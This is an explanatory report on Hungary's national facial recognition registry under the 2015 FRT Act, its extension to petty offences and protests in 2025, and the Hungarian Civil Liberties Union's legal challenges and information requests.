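# The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ) on Hungary's state facial recognition system

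## The national registry of face templates and how experts search it

Hungary's state facial recognition system consists of a national registry of face templates, software that compares a photograph with those templates, and forensic experts who judge the results. A face template is a string of characters that software computes from a photograph of a face. A computer can measure how similar two faces are by comparing their templates. Parliament created the registry through Act CLXXXVIII of 2015 (the FRT Act), and the system went into operation on 15 March 2016. The templates come from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences, so the registry covers the general population, not just people with a police record.

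The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (Társaság a Szabadságjogokért, TASZ) has contested the registry since the government proposed it. TASZ is a non-governmental organisation, founded in 1994, that gives legal aid, takes cases to court and monitors legislation. In its 2015 annual report (*éves jelentés 2015*), it described a shift from fighting isolated violations to opposing what it saw as the systematic dismantling of human rights protection. In an opinion on a planned electronic identity card, TASZ opposed on principle any measure that widens the state's power over information for the sake of efficiency or official convenience.

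The registry of face templates works with still images. Hungary also has a separate, video-based facial recognition system, which belongs to a secret service, the Special Service for National Security. In 2019, TASZ asked the data protection authority, NAIH, to investigate the video system. According to TASZ's *Surveilled but not consulted*, the inquiry found no mass surveillance, only use in individual cases.

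### What the FRT Act created

Parliament adopted the Act on 17 November 2015. The enacted text, the Országgyűlés' *2015. évi . . . törvény az arcképelemzési nyilvántartásról és az arcképelemző rendszerről* (2015), appeared ten days later in the official gazette, Magyar Közlöny's *183. szám* (2015). Parliament has since amended the Act, and the original did not include some of the current rules, such as the requirement of two experts.

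The Act requires names and templates to be stored separately. Each office that runs a source database, such as the one for identity cards, gives every photograph a connection code, a technical identifier that leads back to the person's photograph and name in that database. The office sends the photograph and code to a central body, which computes the template, files it with the code and immediately deletes its copy of the photograph. The registry therefore holds templates and codes but no photographs or names. The code must not reveal any personal identifier, and no authority may use it to link other databases. Only the central body may hold the full set of templates.

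In the 2015 text, the sources are the national register of personal data and addresses, the asylum register, four parts of the immigration register (including visas and residence permits) and, for citizens missing from the address register, the passport register. Driving-licence photographs were included indirectly. The offices that kept passport and driving-licence records had 30 days to copy their photographs into the address register, which then passed them on. Criminal records seem to have been added later. Gárdonyi (2020), in *Still Image Face Recognition in Hungary*, still treated offenders' photographs as a possible extension. By 2025 they were among the sources, according to *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis from the European Digital Rights network (EDRi).

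Many people have more than one template in the registry, because the source offices must submit every photograph they hold of a person, and each new one within three days. The central body deletes an older template after a set period, but only if a newer template of the same person exists, so the rule sets no end date for the newest one. The period is 15 years for photographs from the address register, 10 for asylum records and between 6 and 20 for the various immigration records.

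The Act defines a template as unfit for reconstructing the photograph it was made from, but contains no test of whether a given piece of software meets this legal requirement. According to Biometric Update's *Hungarian government proposes storing biometric data of citizens*, NAIH warned in November 2014 that it would be difficult to use an encoding from which nobody could recover the photographs. The authority also foresaw serious consequences if the originals survived or reached the police without authorisation.

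Even if the definition holds, it guards against a fairly narrow danger, the theft of the registry on its own. An authority with a connection code and the right to use it does not need to rebuild a face, because the code leads to the original photograph. A template also serves to recognise a person even if nobody can turn it back into a picture.

The 2015 Act lists fifteen purposes. Several concern crime: preventing and prosecuting it, tracing wanted and missing people, identifying prisoners on arrival, protecting witnesses and helping foreign authorities. Others concern people applying for identity documents, citizenship or asylum, foreigners in immigration proceedings, and anyone crossing the border. The rest include naming unidentified bodies, guarding politicians and public buildings, and supporting the secret services' covert work.

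The bodies that may request a match include investigators, prosecutors, courts, prisons, the immigration and asylum authorities, the parliamentary guard, the counter-terrorism police and the secret services. Their rights differ. An office that issues identity cards may only check that applicants are who they claim to be, while investigators may ask for the name of an unknown suspect. The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences (NSZKK, 2025) replied to TASZ that 219 bodies had a valid cooperation agreement.

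### The decrees and the police order

The Act left the details to lower-level rules. The interior minister's Decree 78/2015 governs daily operation, and NSZKK and Gárdonyi both say the cooperation agreements are based on it, while EDRi traces them to the 2016 government decree. The ministerial decree also gives the experts 24 hours, instead of the Act's eight working days, if a child is at risk, if there is an imminent and severe threat to public or national security, or if the case is a law enforcement priority. In a state of emergency or a migration crisis, the limit can fall to three hours, even outside office hours. The system must run separately from all others, in premises with electronic access control.

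The 2015 Act assigned both storage and matching to one central body, but a later amending text from the Országgyűlés separates the body that keeps the registry from the body that analyses faces. Under Government Decree 350/2016, the forensic institute took over matching from a central administrative office on 1 January 2017. Who operates the system in practice is still disputed.

Order 11/2016, which the national police issued for their own staff, covers how to request a match, how to photograph unidentified bodies and what quality of image to send. The image should show a well-lit face, turned no more than 30 degrees to the side, without a hat or sunglasses. By 2020 Gárdonyi, who worked at the forensic institute, considered the image rules obsolete because the software could handle much poorer pictures. The institute's working advice was to send any photograph in which an acquaintance would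 recognise the person.

### Checking one identity and searching the whole registry

Software can compare faces in two ways. Verification compares a photograph with the stored template of the person someone claims to be. Identification compares the photograph with every template in the registry and returns the people who look most similar. Verification is often enough for a passport office that doubts an applicant's identity, but the police need identification when they have only a camera still of a robber. The forensic institute's work in 2020 was essentially all identification.

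The difference also matters legally, because the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act excludes verification systems from its rules on remote biometric identification. *„Valós idejű” távoli biometrikus azonosítás és jogi szabályozás* (Szabó, 2024) explains that they are excluded because they probably have little effect on fundamental rights, whereas identification systems can process the data of large numbers of people who take no active part.

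Section 11 of the Hungarian Act of 2015 covers identification, and section 12 covers verification. For verification, the source office supplies the person's connection code, and the central body compares the new photograph with the template under that code. However, EDRi cites section 12 for the experts' search of the whole registry, while Gárdonyi traces the two-expert rule to a later paragraph of section 11.

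### How expert comparison works

Expert comparison is the procedure in which two experts must independently confirm a match. The Act and the accounts of Gárdonyi and EDRi together give this sequence:

1. An officer with written authorisation sends a photograph through a closed system, stating the purpose and the case. The officer's agency must hold the photograph lawfully.
2. The photograph reaches the experts without the name of the agency, the case or the legal ground. NSZKK gives impartiality as the reason.
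3. Two analysts, in separate rooms and unaware of each other's work, upload the photograph to the software, after editing it if the quality is poor. The software computes a template, compares it with the registry and produces a list of the most similar candidates.
4. The analysts may use the candidates' connection codes to call up the original photographs, along with the date of each photograph and the person's sex and year of birth. They do not see names.
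5. Each analyst decides which candidates match, if any. A candidate counts only if both have chosen it independently. They then agree on a joint opinion.
6. The institute sends the agency the connection code of the match, or reports that there is none. The submitted photograph and the ones the analysts called up are then erased.
7. The agency uses the code to request the person's data from the source database, in a separate procedure. It may use the code only in that case and must delete it on the second working day after receiving it.

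Hiding the case from the analysts prevents them from leaning towards a suspect whom the police already favour. The value of the second analyst is harder to judge. Gárdonyi writes that the two agree on an opinion before the answer goes out, but does not explain what happens when they disagree. Both analysts also start from candidate lists the same software produces. If the software leaves out the right person, a second analyst will not correct the omission, and a close lookalike may mislead them both.

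The analysts contribute trained visual judgement. Mészáros and Petrétei (2023), in *Az arcképelemzés és az arckép-azonosítás mint klasszikus kriminalisztikai szakterület*, liken their work to fingerprint, handwriting and firearms examination, in which an expert compares images by eye. Gárdonyi reports that the Hungarian service came second in a 2019 European experiment involving 27 countries and has held a quality-management certificate since July 2020. Neither fact establishes the rate of false matches. The closest figure to a success rate comes from an experiment with photographs of 56 dead people, in which the institute's staff found a match in the candidate list for 41. This result measures the software's performance on difficult material and doesn't show how often two experts agree on the wrong person.

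The Act also lets NAIH inspect the registry and requires the central body to keep a log of data transfers for twenty years. People may ask the office that holds their photograph whether an authority has received data about them. The authorities may refuse to answer on grounds set out in other laws, but they must then give written reasons and explain how to appeal.

### TASZ's objection and the government's case

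TASZ objected before the bill became law. According to Szeles, in *Hungarian Government Plans Photo Registration of the Entire Population*, TASZ's first reaction was that the proposal did not appear to justify keeping complete records of the population, and that such records were unnecessary and unconstitutional. TASZ added that a database open to various institutions for broadly defined purposes would severely restrict the right to personal data protection.

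Under Hungary's Fundamental Law, which Szabó quotes, the state may restrict a fundamental right only to protect another right or a constitutional value, only as far as is strictly necessary, and in proportion to the aim. If the police could achieve the same aims without storing face templates of nearly everyone, the registry would fail that test however well the state guarded it.

In September 2015, XpatLoop's *New Facial Database Of All Hungarian Citizens Planned* reported that the interior ministry wanted the database to combat forged foreign identity papers, help law enforcement, identify unknown bodies and protect politicians. The ministry listed eighteen possible uses and expected a cost of 4 billion forints, then about 14.4 million dollars. According to Gárdonyi, the reasoning attached to the Act refers to a strategic objective, dating from 2013, to bring all Hungarian citizens, at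 home or abroad, into the register of personal data and addresses.

Part of this answers TASZ's objections. A search for someone who holds papers under two names works only if the registry covers everyone who holds papers, and identifying a body also depends on broad coverage because the body could be anyone's. Keeping the templates separate from people's names also addresses some of the data protection concerns, and NAIH (2016) later stated that lawmakers had taken its proposals on the registry into account.

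The answer is much weaker on necessity. A list of uses shows only that a complete registry would be convenient, and a strategic objective of including every citizen restates the plan that TASZ was asking the government to justify. A good reason for comparing passport applicants with the whole population does not justify using the same templates to guard public buildings or support covert surveillance. Socialist members of parliament's legislative committee made a narrower attempt to limit the bill. MSZP's *Javaslat módosítási szándék megfogalmazásához* would have removed the operational protection of buildings from the purposes.

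The defence and law enforcement committee did not question the ministry about any of this. According to the minutes of its meeting of 27 October 2015 (Országgyűlés, *Jegyzőkönyv*, 2015), the ministry's representative confirmed that the bill complied with the house rules and had nothing to add. No member asked to speak. The committee approved its report by six votes, with two abstentions. The whole meeting, which also covered three other bills, lasted 52 minutes.

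Later changes support TASZ's complaint about the registry's widely defined purposes. In May 2020 the list of purposes grew to include police identity checks and verifying the identity of people who use electronic administration. The police also gained the power to use the registry for petty offences, meaning offences below the level of a crime, if the penalty included detention. In March 2025 parliament removed the detention condition, which opened the registry to every petty offence through an automatic comparison that does not involve the two experts.

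## Automatic matching for petty offences and protests

Automatic comparison lets the police search the registry without sending the photograph to the forensic institute's analysts. Section 12/A of the FRT Act governs it. EDRi and Háttér Society, TASZ and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), written for a United Nations expert on freedom of assembly, describe the procedure in similar terms:

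1. The police open a petty offence procedure or check someone's identity.
2. An officer connects directly to the matching system and sends a still image. It may come from a street camera, police footage of a demonstration or any other source.
3. The software computes a template from the image and compares it with the templates in the registry.
4. The system returns the connection codes of the five closest matches.
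5. The police decide which of the five may be the suspect.
6. The police use the codes to request photographs from the source databases.

According to EDRi, the officer chooses a suspect before the photographs are requested. But a connection code shows neither a face nor a name, so the officer would have little basis for choosing without the photographs and probably sees all five first.

Automatic comparison is done without the two independent analysts who must confirm a match in expert comparison. The person who picks the suspect works for the body looking for one and knows what the case is about. Neither account mentions a second opinion or any training in comparing faces. The police also receive codes that lead to people an analyst would have ruled out.

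Neither account says when parliament added section 12/A. Its number suggests that parliament added it after passing the original Act, and it must be older than the amendments of March 2025. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026) says the police could already use automatic comparison for crimes and for petty offences punishable by detention, while EDRi and the joint submission mention only petty offences and identity checks. The section may date from May 2020, when police identity checks became one of the registry's purposes, or from a later amendment on petty offences.

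### Five matches for one face

If the police send one photograph and the system returns five codes belonging to five different people, at least four of them are not the person in the photograph. For 1,000 photographs from a march, the system would return 5,000 codes, and at least 4,000 would lead to someone else. The number of individuals could be lower, because the same person may turn up in several searches.

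If a person has several templates in the registry, two or more of the five codes may lead to that person, and the search would then expose fewer people. If all five belonged to the marcher, it would expose nobody else.

The marcher may also be missing from the registry, which is likely for a tourist from another EU country. Neither EDRi nor the joint submission mentions a minimum similarity below which the system returns nothing, so a search for someone not in the registry may still return five codes, all of them wrong. If 50 of the 1,000 marchers were missing, and each search returned five different people, at least 4,050 of the 5,000 codes would lead to someone else.

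For most of the people these codes belong to, the only harm would be that a police officer looks at their photograph. The greater danger is that the officer picks the wrong person. If this happened in one search out of a hundred, officers would wrongly single out ten people in this example. The real error rate is unknown, and the authorities refused to tell TASZ how accurate the software is.

### From crimes to every petty offence

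The police could originally use face matching to investigate crimes but not petty offences. According to the joint submission, the law has allowed it for petty offences since 2024, but at first only to identify a suspect and only if the offence was punishable by detention. Offences connected with demonstrations did not qualify. Since 15 April 2025, the police have been able to use it for any petty offence, including those punishable only by a fine.

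Parliament made the change with only a few edits. It repealed the earlier permission in section 117 of the Petty Offence Act, which was among the rules for offences punishable by detention. It then added a new paragraph to section 56 that does not require the offence to be punishable by detention. The Hungarian courts' website, birosag.hu (2025), described the two provisions as essentially the same in content. In the FRT Act, parliament made preventing and detecting petty offences in general a purpose of the registry and deleted a reference to detention from a heading.

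EDRi points out that the new rule covers even jaywalking. Euronews (2025) cited Hungarian media reports that the changes might allow the use of facial recognition against littering and traffic offences.

### The link to the assembly ban

The same law banned assemblies on LGBTQ themes. Parliament adopted it on 18 March 2025, within 24 hours and without public debate, according to EDRi. In the official English translation, njt.hu's *Act III of 2025* (2025), a new section 13/A of the Assembly Act forbids any assembly that violates section 6/A of the Child Protection Act or presents the core element of content prohibited there. Since 2021, section 6/A had barred minors from content that depicts or promotes homosexuality, sex change or a gender identity different from the sex at birth.

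Act III also made taking part in such an assembly a petty offence. Because face matching now covered every petty offence, the police could compare a marcher's photograph with those in the registry.

Attending a prohibited assembly is not enough to commit the offence. The person must have come in response to an announcement and must take part even though the police have explicitly said at the scene that the assembly is prohibited. Face matching may show who was present, but not whether they heard the police.

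Fines can reach 500 euros, according to the joint submission. The state collects unpaid fines as taxes, and an appeal does not delay collection. Offenders cannot do community service or serve time in detention instead of paying. The submission argues that this removes a form of civil disobedience in which protesters refuse to pay and openly accept another penalty.

Under the Criminal Code, organising a banned assembly carries up to one year in prison. Covering one's face at any assembly, banned or not, carries the same maximum sentence, so a marcher who puts on a mask to avoid a fine for a petty offence commits a crime.

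This rule still applied in June 2026, when the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Vonulj szabadon!* (2026) advised people going to that year's Budapest Pride. The guide said they could wear sunglasses, hats, hoods and face paint, which the police had never objected to. It advised against medical masks because officers sometimes made people remove them.

The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, interpreted the assembly ban broadly. According to the joint submission, its judgments mean that police may ban an assembly because one of the speakers is known to belong to the LGBTQ community. The risk of a fine and a search in the registry therefore extended well beyond Pride marches.

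### Child protection and TASZ's objections

The governing majority presented the law as a child-protection measure. According to its preamble, protecting children required banning people from holding or knowingly joining a prohibited assembly, and the fines would go towards child protection. A constitutional amendment of the same year placed children's right to protection and moral development above every other right except the right to life.

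This reasoning does not explain the extension of face matching, and the preamble contains nothing about it. The official reasoning for the relevant sections, in Magyar Közlöny, repeats that the authorities may use face matching to identify petty offence suspects and describes the remaining changes as technical. If the aim was to enforce the ban on certain marches, parliament could have allowed face matching for that offence alone, but it also allowed it for others, including jaywalking.

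In a joint legal analysis, TASZ, EDRi and other organisations call the law strikingly disproportionate because it covers every petty offence, however minor. According to the joint submission, the police record almost all assemblies, using handheld cameras, vehicles and drones, and may open a petty offence procedure on the spot without a judge's permission. The law sets no limit on how many people one procedure may cover. The police may keep the footage while the procedure lasts, so they can search it for faces long after the assembly has ended.

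A defender of the law could reply that a ban has little effect if the police cannot identify those who break it. Officers can check the identity of only a small part of a large crowd, whereas software can process photographs of thousands of people. But the limit on how many people officers could check also protected peaceful marchers from mass fines. Removing it requires a stronger justification than police convenience, particularly when the offence is attending a peaceful protest.

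TASZ also argues that the law deters people from protesting. In a statement on 25 March 2025, it objected to the "blanket use" of facial recognition to identify people who attend Pride or related events. Attendance may reveal someone's political opinions or sexual orientation, and people who fear a record of this may stay at home, even if the system does not work. Experts cited by Euronews doubted that the state had the technical resources to surveil the march, but people deciding whether to attend could not check this.

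### Budapest Pride and Pécs Pride in 2025

Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 as a city government event, an arrangement meant to protect it from the ban. The police opened an investigation into the mayor, but the authorities announced they would not start petty offence procedures against participants.

In Pécs, a city in southern Hungary, the police banned the march and the Kúria upheld the ban. The organiser held it anyway, and the police questioned him as a criminal suspect. In early 2026, prosecutors charged the mayor of Budapest and the Pécs organiser. They dropped the charges on 4 June (Wahl, 2026, *Hungary*).

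No published evidence shows that the police ran participants' photographs through the registry at either march. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, published by TASZ's partner the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), reports that people spotted facial recognition vans at both events. It does not say who saw them or how they recognised the equipment. A van with cameras could supply still images for automatic comparison, but an observer outside cannot tell whether anyone is using them that way.

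The joint submission states that the police may legally use footage of peaceful protesters to identify them, but it does not describe any search using footage from either march. Face matching requires an open procedure, so the promise not to pursue participants in Budapest left little reason to search for them. The investigation into the mayor was a possible legal ground for searching the registry, but no source connects it to such a search. For Pécs, the submission describes the case against the organiser but mentions no fines for ordinary marchers.

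The turnout in Budapest is the best available evidence on deterrence, and it counts against the strongest version of TASZ's argument. ECNL gives an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 people, a record for the event. The threat of fines and face matching did not keep the crowd away, and the ban may have drawn people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

However, the figure does not show who stayed at home. People who conceal their sexual orientation from their family or employer have more to lose if they are identified than others who march in solidarity, and their absence may go unnoticed in a large crowd. A march backed by the city government is also a poor guide to how people would behave at a smaller event without such protection. To measure the effect, researchers would need to ask people who considered going but decided against it.

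There is more direct evidence that the law hindered organisers, but it concerns the assembly ban rather than face matching. In May 2025, the police accepted a small rainbow march, then banned a larger event with the same agenda less than two weeks later. The Kúria overturned the ban, but too late for the organisers to hold the event responsibly on the planned day. When they changed the date, the police treated this as a new notification and issued a new ban, which the Kúria eventually upheld.

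### The change of government and the June 2026 proposal

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 with 141 of the 199 seats, enough to amend the constitution. Nine days later, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law behind section 6/A violated EU law. According to Wahl, this was the first time the Court had found a breach of the EU's fundamental values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union. The case dated from 2022 and did not concern the later extension of face matching.

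Magyar became prime minister on 9 May. The police accepted the notification for Budapest Pride on 27 June, and the Helsinki Committee told peaceful participants that they did not risk a fine. But the 2025 provisions remained in force, so participants' protection from fines depended on how the authorities chose to apply the law.

On 18 June, TASZ and five other organisations asked the government and parliament to repeal those provisions. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) lists Amnesty International Hungary, Háttér Society, the Helsinki Committee and the foundation that organises Budapest Pride among the signatories. The six organisations sent the proposal to the prime minister, two other ministers and the members of three parliamentary committees.

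The proposal would repeal section 13/A and the petty offence rules that parliament added in 2025 to enforce it. The organisations argued that section 13/A could not remain in force because it applied a provision that the EU Court had found unlawful. They also asked parliament to immediately restrict automatic comparison under the FRT Act to no more than its scope before the 2025 amendments. A public consultation on how serious an offence must be to justify face matching would follow. According to the proposal, Hungary had held no such consultation even when it first introduced the technology.

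These demands are much narrower than TASZ's 2015 objection to the registry itself. The first step would leave the registry in place and still let the police use automatic comparison for petty offences punishable by detention. The lack of an expert check would remain a problem, though in fewer cases. The consultation could go further, but the proposal does not commit parliament to a particular outcome.

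### The vote of 13 October 2026

On 13 October, parliament amended the child-protection law by 139 votes to 51. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) called it the first significant reversal of Orbán's restrictions on LGBTQ people. The new law drops the ban on portraying or promoting sexual and gender diversity in content that children can access, and instead protects minors from material that can "seriously impair" their development. The package also covers public advertising and infants left in hospitals, according to Vajdaság MA's *Elfogadta a magyar parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026).

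Bayer (2026) reported in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* that human rights advocates welcomed the vote but saw decisive gaps. Human Rights Watch had assessed the reform similarly in September in *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026).

As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether this vote or a later law repealed section 13/A or reversed the 2025 extension of face matching. Benics (2026) reports that the official reasons for the October law concern pornography, sexual exploitation, abuse and other harmful content, and mentions neither the assembly ban nor the FRT Act. But this is a short news report, and the package may contain provisions it leaves out. Settling the question would require checking the current texts of the Assembly Act, the Petty Offence Act and the FRT Act.

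The October vote may have weakened the assembly ban without repealing it. Section 13/A doesn't list prohibited themes itself but relies on section 6/A of the Child Protection Act. If the new wording replaced the old prohibition in section 6/A, the police could no longer ban a march merely because it depicts or promotes homosexuality.

The rules on face matching do not depend on section 6/A, so unless parliament has also amended them, the police can still use automatic comparison for any petty offence. That includes attending a demonstration banned on other grounds, which was already a petty offence before 2025.

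## What TASZ asked the authorities and what they disclosed

Between March and July 2025, TASZ sent freedom of information requests to the main authorities that run or oversee the facial recognition system. Its joint submission with Háttér Society and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee lists the recipients as the forensic institute, the national police headquarters, district police departments, the interior ministry, the Ministry of Energy and NAIH. TASZ asked what the software could do and how the police would use it for petty offences.

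TASZ needed the answers partly to check its own reading of the law. In their joint legal analysis, *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, TASZ, EDRi and two other groups concluded from the legislation that officers could probably connect to the matching system during a demonstration and search for faces from police video. The groups called these assumptions and asked the police to confirm them. They also asked the EU's AI Office to obtain details from Hungary, including how long it takes to get a direct connection, because they doubted the police would answer properly. The joint submission, written in November 2025, mentions no reply from the AI Office.

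### What the forensic institute answered

TASZ's nine questions reached the forensic institute on 31 March 2025. In its reply, NSZKK gave the number of face analysis requests it had received each year:

| Year | Requests received | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13,844 | – |
| 2021 | 13,485 | −3% |
| 2022 | 16,911 | +25% |
| 2023 | 26,258 | +55% |
| 2024 | 28,418 | +8% |

The number of requests doubled in four years, to about 78 a day in 2024. The institute did not explain why the number jumped in 2023. The extension of face matching to every petty offence cannot have caused the jump, because it took effect only in April 2025. The figures are for requests, not people, and TASZ did not ask how many requests led to a match, so the police may have identified far more suspects or just tried more poor photographs.

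TASZ also asked which bodies had cooperation agreements with the institute. The institute gave only their number, 219, and did not explain why it left out the names. It must know the names, since it is a party to the agreements.

TASZ asked about the software's brand, technical parameters, working principle and daily capacity. The institute replied that it only accesses the system as a client and is not the data controller. It gave a similar answer to the questions about automatic comparison, saying this was outside its remit because its own staff carry out all its analyses.

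The answer on capacity is reasonable, since the user of someone else's system may not know its limits, but the answer on the brand is harder to accept, because the analysts use the software every day and presumably know its name, regardless of who is legally responsible for the data in it.

The institute said explicitly that no photographs or biometric data are sent abroad, but TASZ had asked about both procedures and the institute can speak only for its own. The FRT Act also includes helping foreign authorities among its purposes, so Hungary may still send them a name after a match.

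### What the figures leave out

The yearly totals cover only expert comparison, because automatic comparisons bypass the institute.

This gap probably affects most of the five years. Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues (2021), in *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states*, trace automatic matching to amendments that parliament passed on 10 December 2019, which allowed officers to photograph someone without identity papers and receive the five closest matches on the spot. A TASZ presentation from February 2020, *Az arcfelismerő rendszerek nemzetbiztonsági célú alkalmazásának garanciális kérdései*, gives 1 May as the start date for identity checks, but lists them as one-to-one comparisons, not searches. If Ragazzi and colleagues are right, the police have been searching the registry without the institute since 2020, and the true number of searches in 2024 was higher than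 28,418.

The totals also do not show what the searches were for. TASZ asked whether the institute could tell which body had sent a request and for which legal purpose. The institute replied that its analysts receive requests anonymously so that they can work impartially, and that the system's design prevents it from accessing this information.

Because of this anonymity, the institute also cannot tell when an agency uses the system for a purpose the law does not allow that agency, or sends an unusual number of photographs of protesters.

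Keeping the analysts who compare faces impartial is a good reason to hide a request's purpose from them, but not to withhold yearly totals for each purpose. The requesting officer must state the purpose, and the FRT Act requires a log of data transfers, so whoever runs the system could probably count requests by purpose without telling the analysts anything.

The police told TASZ that they collect no data on wrongful identifications. TASZ and its partners object that ministerial rules require statistics on all petty offence procedures. The objection is incomplete, because the police could count every procedure without recording which ones began with a wrongful identification. But if nobody records these errors, neither TASZ nor the police can show whether the system is reliable.

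TASZ also asked how the police would manage if the software identified thousands of demonstrators at once. The police cited only the Petty Offence Act, which allows them to merge related cases. It remained unclear which police unit would be responsible if a march passed through several districts.

### Who controls the system

In their 2025 analysis, TASZ and its partners described the matching system as the institute's. EDRi's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* also describes the institute as running it, but the institute says it does not. By November 2025 TASZ had changed its account, and the joint submission names the Ministry of Energy as the operator.

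The energy ministry also dealt with digital administration. In June 2025, NAIH reviewed the ministry's draft decree on the population register and identity card photographs. In July, it reviewed the ministry's draft decrees on the "digital state". NAIH had no comments on either occasion.

Most likely, the ministry ran the software and the institute supplied the analysts. This would fit the later amendment to the FRT Act that separates keeping the registry from analysing faces. The joint submission does not record how TASZ learned of the ministry's role or the ministry's reply to its request.

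The operator of the software is not necessarily the data controller. An unrelated privacy notice from the interior ministry (Belügyminisztérium), *Adatkezelési tájékoztató* (2025), defines a controller as the legal person that, alone or with others, determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. The controller has to answer people's requests about their data and correct mistakes.

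Several bodies can share the role of controller, so the institute may be one even if it is also a client. Its analysts call up people's photographs and decide who matches. But the institute does not choose the purpose of a search, and the law prescribes much of the procedure.

If the police wrongly match a woman's face and she is fined for a march she did not attend, she can appeal. But to find out how the mistake happened, she needs the image the police submitted, the list of matches and the officer's reason for choosing her. The police should have the image. The office that issued her identity card can tell her whether an authority received her data, but it took no part in the comparison. To learn why the software returned her photograph, she would have to ask whoever runs the matching system.

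If each body tells her that another is the controller, she may run out of time to appeal before she finds the right one. Even if she wins, her template stays in the registry, and the next search for the same marcher may list her as a match again.

NAIH (2025) described a similar problem with municipal cameras. In several pending cases, someone other than the body named in the law was running a town's surveillance system. As a result, according to NAIH, nobody was enforcing the data protection guarantees in that law.

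### The complaint to NAIH

In July 2025, TASZ complained to NAIH about the authorities' systematic refusal to disclose information. It argued that the refusal violated the constitutional rights of access to public information and informational self-determination (the right to decide what happens to one's data). NAIH is responsible for both areas, but it was also one of the authorities TASZ had sent requests to, which put it in an awkward position to judge the replies.

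As of early December 2026, no outcome of the complaint is publicly known.

A letter from NAIH (2026) in another of TASZ's information cases explains how such an investigation works. It lasts two months, not counting the time NAIH spends waiting for an authority to supply the facts. An authority that has refused to answer TASZ can therefore delay the investigation by answering NAIH slowly. The investigation is not a formal administrative procedure, and the person who complained may also go to court. If NAIH treated the 2025 complaint the same way, the two months would have ended by September unless it was waiting for replies.

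NAIH's investigations also rose from 3,561 to 4,855 in a year, according to its *Report on its activities in 2025* (2026). The increase might explain a delay of some months, but hardly one of more than a year.

In proposals for reforming the freedom of information law, TASZ lawyers Perczel and Hegyi (2026) wrote that state bodies treat people who request data as opponents, although the state has a duty to disclose it. The lawyers are not neutral, but the institute's failure to name the 219 bodies fits their description. They also accuse the outgoing government of systematically destroying documents before it handed over power. If records on face matching were destroyed, the new government may be unable to answer some of TASZ's questions.

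### NAIH's ruling on a town's cameras

NAIH has taken a strict view of facial recognition in at least one case, which the law firm CMS describes in *Hungarian data protection regulator ruling highlights shortcomings of facial-recognition via CCTV*. A municipality had installed facial recognition software in a network of 39 cameras. It argued that crime had risen sharply and that offenders disappeared among the thousands of people who visited the nightclubs on its promenade. It said the software would also save investigators days of watching footage.

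NAIH ruled the data processing unlawful, even though nobody had activated the facial recognition function. It found that the risks did not justify the technology and that the municipality had no legal power to process biometric data. It fined the technical provider 500,000 forints, about 1,250 euros.

The municipality's reasoning resembles the argument for searching the registry for faces from a demonstration. But parliament has given the police the legal power the municipality lacked, so NAIH could not reject the national system on the same ground.

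NAIH also criticised the agreement between the municipality and the police for not setting out who had to protect the data, answer people's requests, keep records and deal with data breaches. Some users shared a login, so nobody could tell who had done what. In its requests, TASZ raised the same question of responsibility about the state facial recognition system, which covers most of the population.

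NAIH also investigates systems run by the police. *Vizsgálja a NAIH, jogszerű-e az okosórás házi őrizeti rendszer adatkezelése* (M.A., 2026) reported that NAIH had opened an inquiry into electronic house arrest, which the national police monitor with Chinese-made smartwatches. A representative of the previous supplier had complained that the watches communicated without encryption. So NAIH can act on an outsider's complaint about the police, although this inquiry began after the change of government.

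### The secret service's video system

Before 2025, much of TASZ's work on facial recognition concerned the separate video system of the Special Service for National Security. TASZ later cited figures from the NAIH investigation it had requested in 2019: in 2018 the system generated 6,000 matches, which led to 209 identity checks and four arrests.

TASZ's 2020 presentation lists these figures under the secret service's own system, not the national registry. That system compares faces in moving images with a watch list. The reference images come from the agency that orders the surveillance or from police warrants. The presentation's Hungarian term for the four arrests, *előállítás*, means that officers took the people to a police station.

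Ragazzi and colleagues give the year as 2019 and the number of checks as about 250. The year is more likely to be 2018, which appears in both of TASZ's accounts. Ragazzi and colleagues may have confused the year of NAIH's report with the year of the data.

About 5,800 of the matches did not lead to an identity check. Some of these may have been correct, because an agency that is secretly following someone may not want officers to stop that person. The figures therefore cannot serve as an error rate, even for the video system.

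In the individual cases NAIH found, the service used the system for a limited time and area. But surveillance within that area can be very broad. According to TASZ's presentation, the service uses enough cameras to cover every approach route. To find one wanted person, the software must examine the face of everyone who passes.

The service did not need outside authorisation for this. TASZ compared the arrangement with the shortcomings the European Court of Human Rights had found in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*, a case about secret surveillance. These included no prior approval by a judge, no effective outside review and no later notification of the people under surveillance. A minister's approval was not an effective safeguard, because a minister is a political member of the executive.

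### Project Dragonfly and TASZ's position in 2021

TASZ's concern grew when the government began to store images from public cameras centrally under Project Dragonfly (Szitakötő). The interior ministry presented the bill for it in 2018. According to Ragazzi and colleagues, the plan was to connect about 35,000 cameras and 25,000 terabytes of footage, for an estimated 50 billion forints (160 million euros). The images came from streets, public transport, main roads and banks. NAIH's president, Attila Péterfalvi, warned that the bill gave too little weight to data protection, but the government went ahead.

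The project's technical description does not mention live facial recognition, and there is no public evidence that anyone has run it across all 35,000 cameras. TASZ objected that the law would not prevent this. In its January 2021 statement, it said the secret services could access the stored images and apply facial recognition to them on their directors' orders alone.

The statement accompanied INCLO (2021), a report on 13 countries by an international network of civil liberties groups. TASZ's Ádám Remport, who wrote the Hungarian chapter, said that the use of facial recognition was "at the discretion of the secret service" and that the existing legal framework had no provisions on it. The latter was true of the National Security Services Act but not of Hungarian law as a whole, because the FRT Act had regulated matching with still images since 2015.

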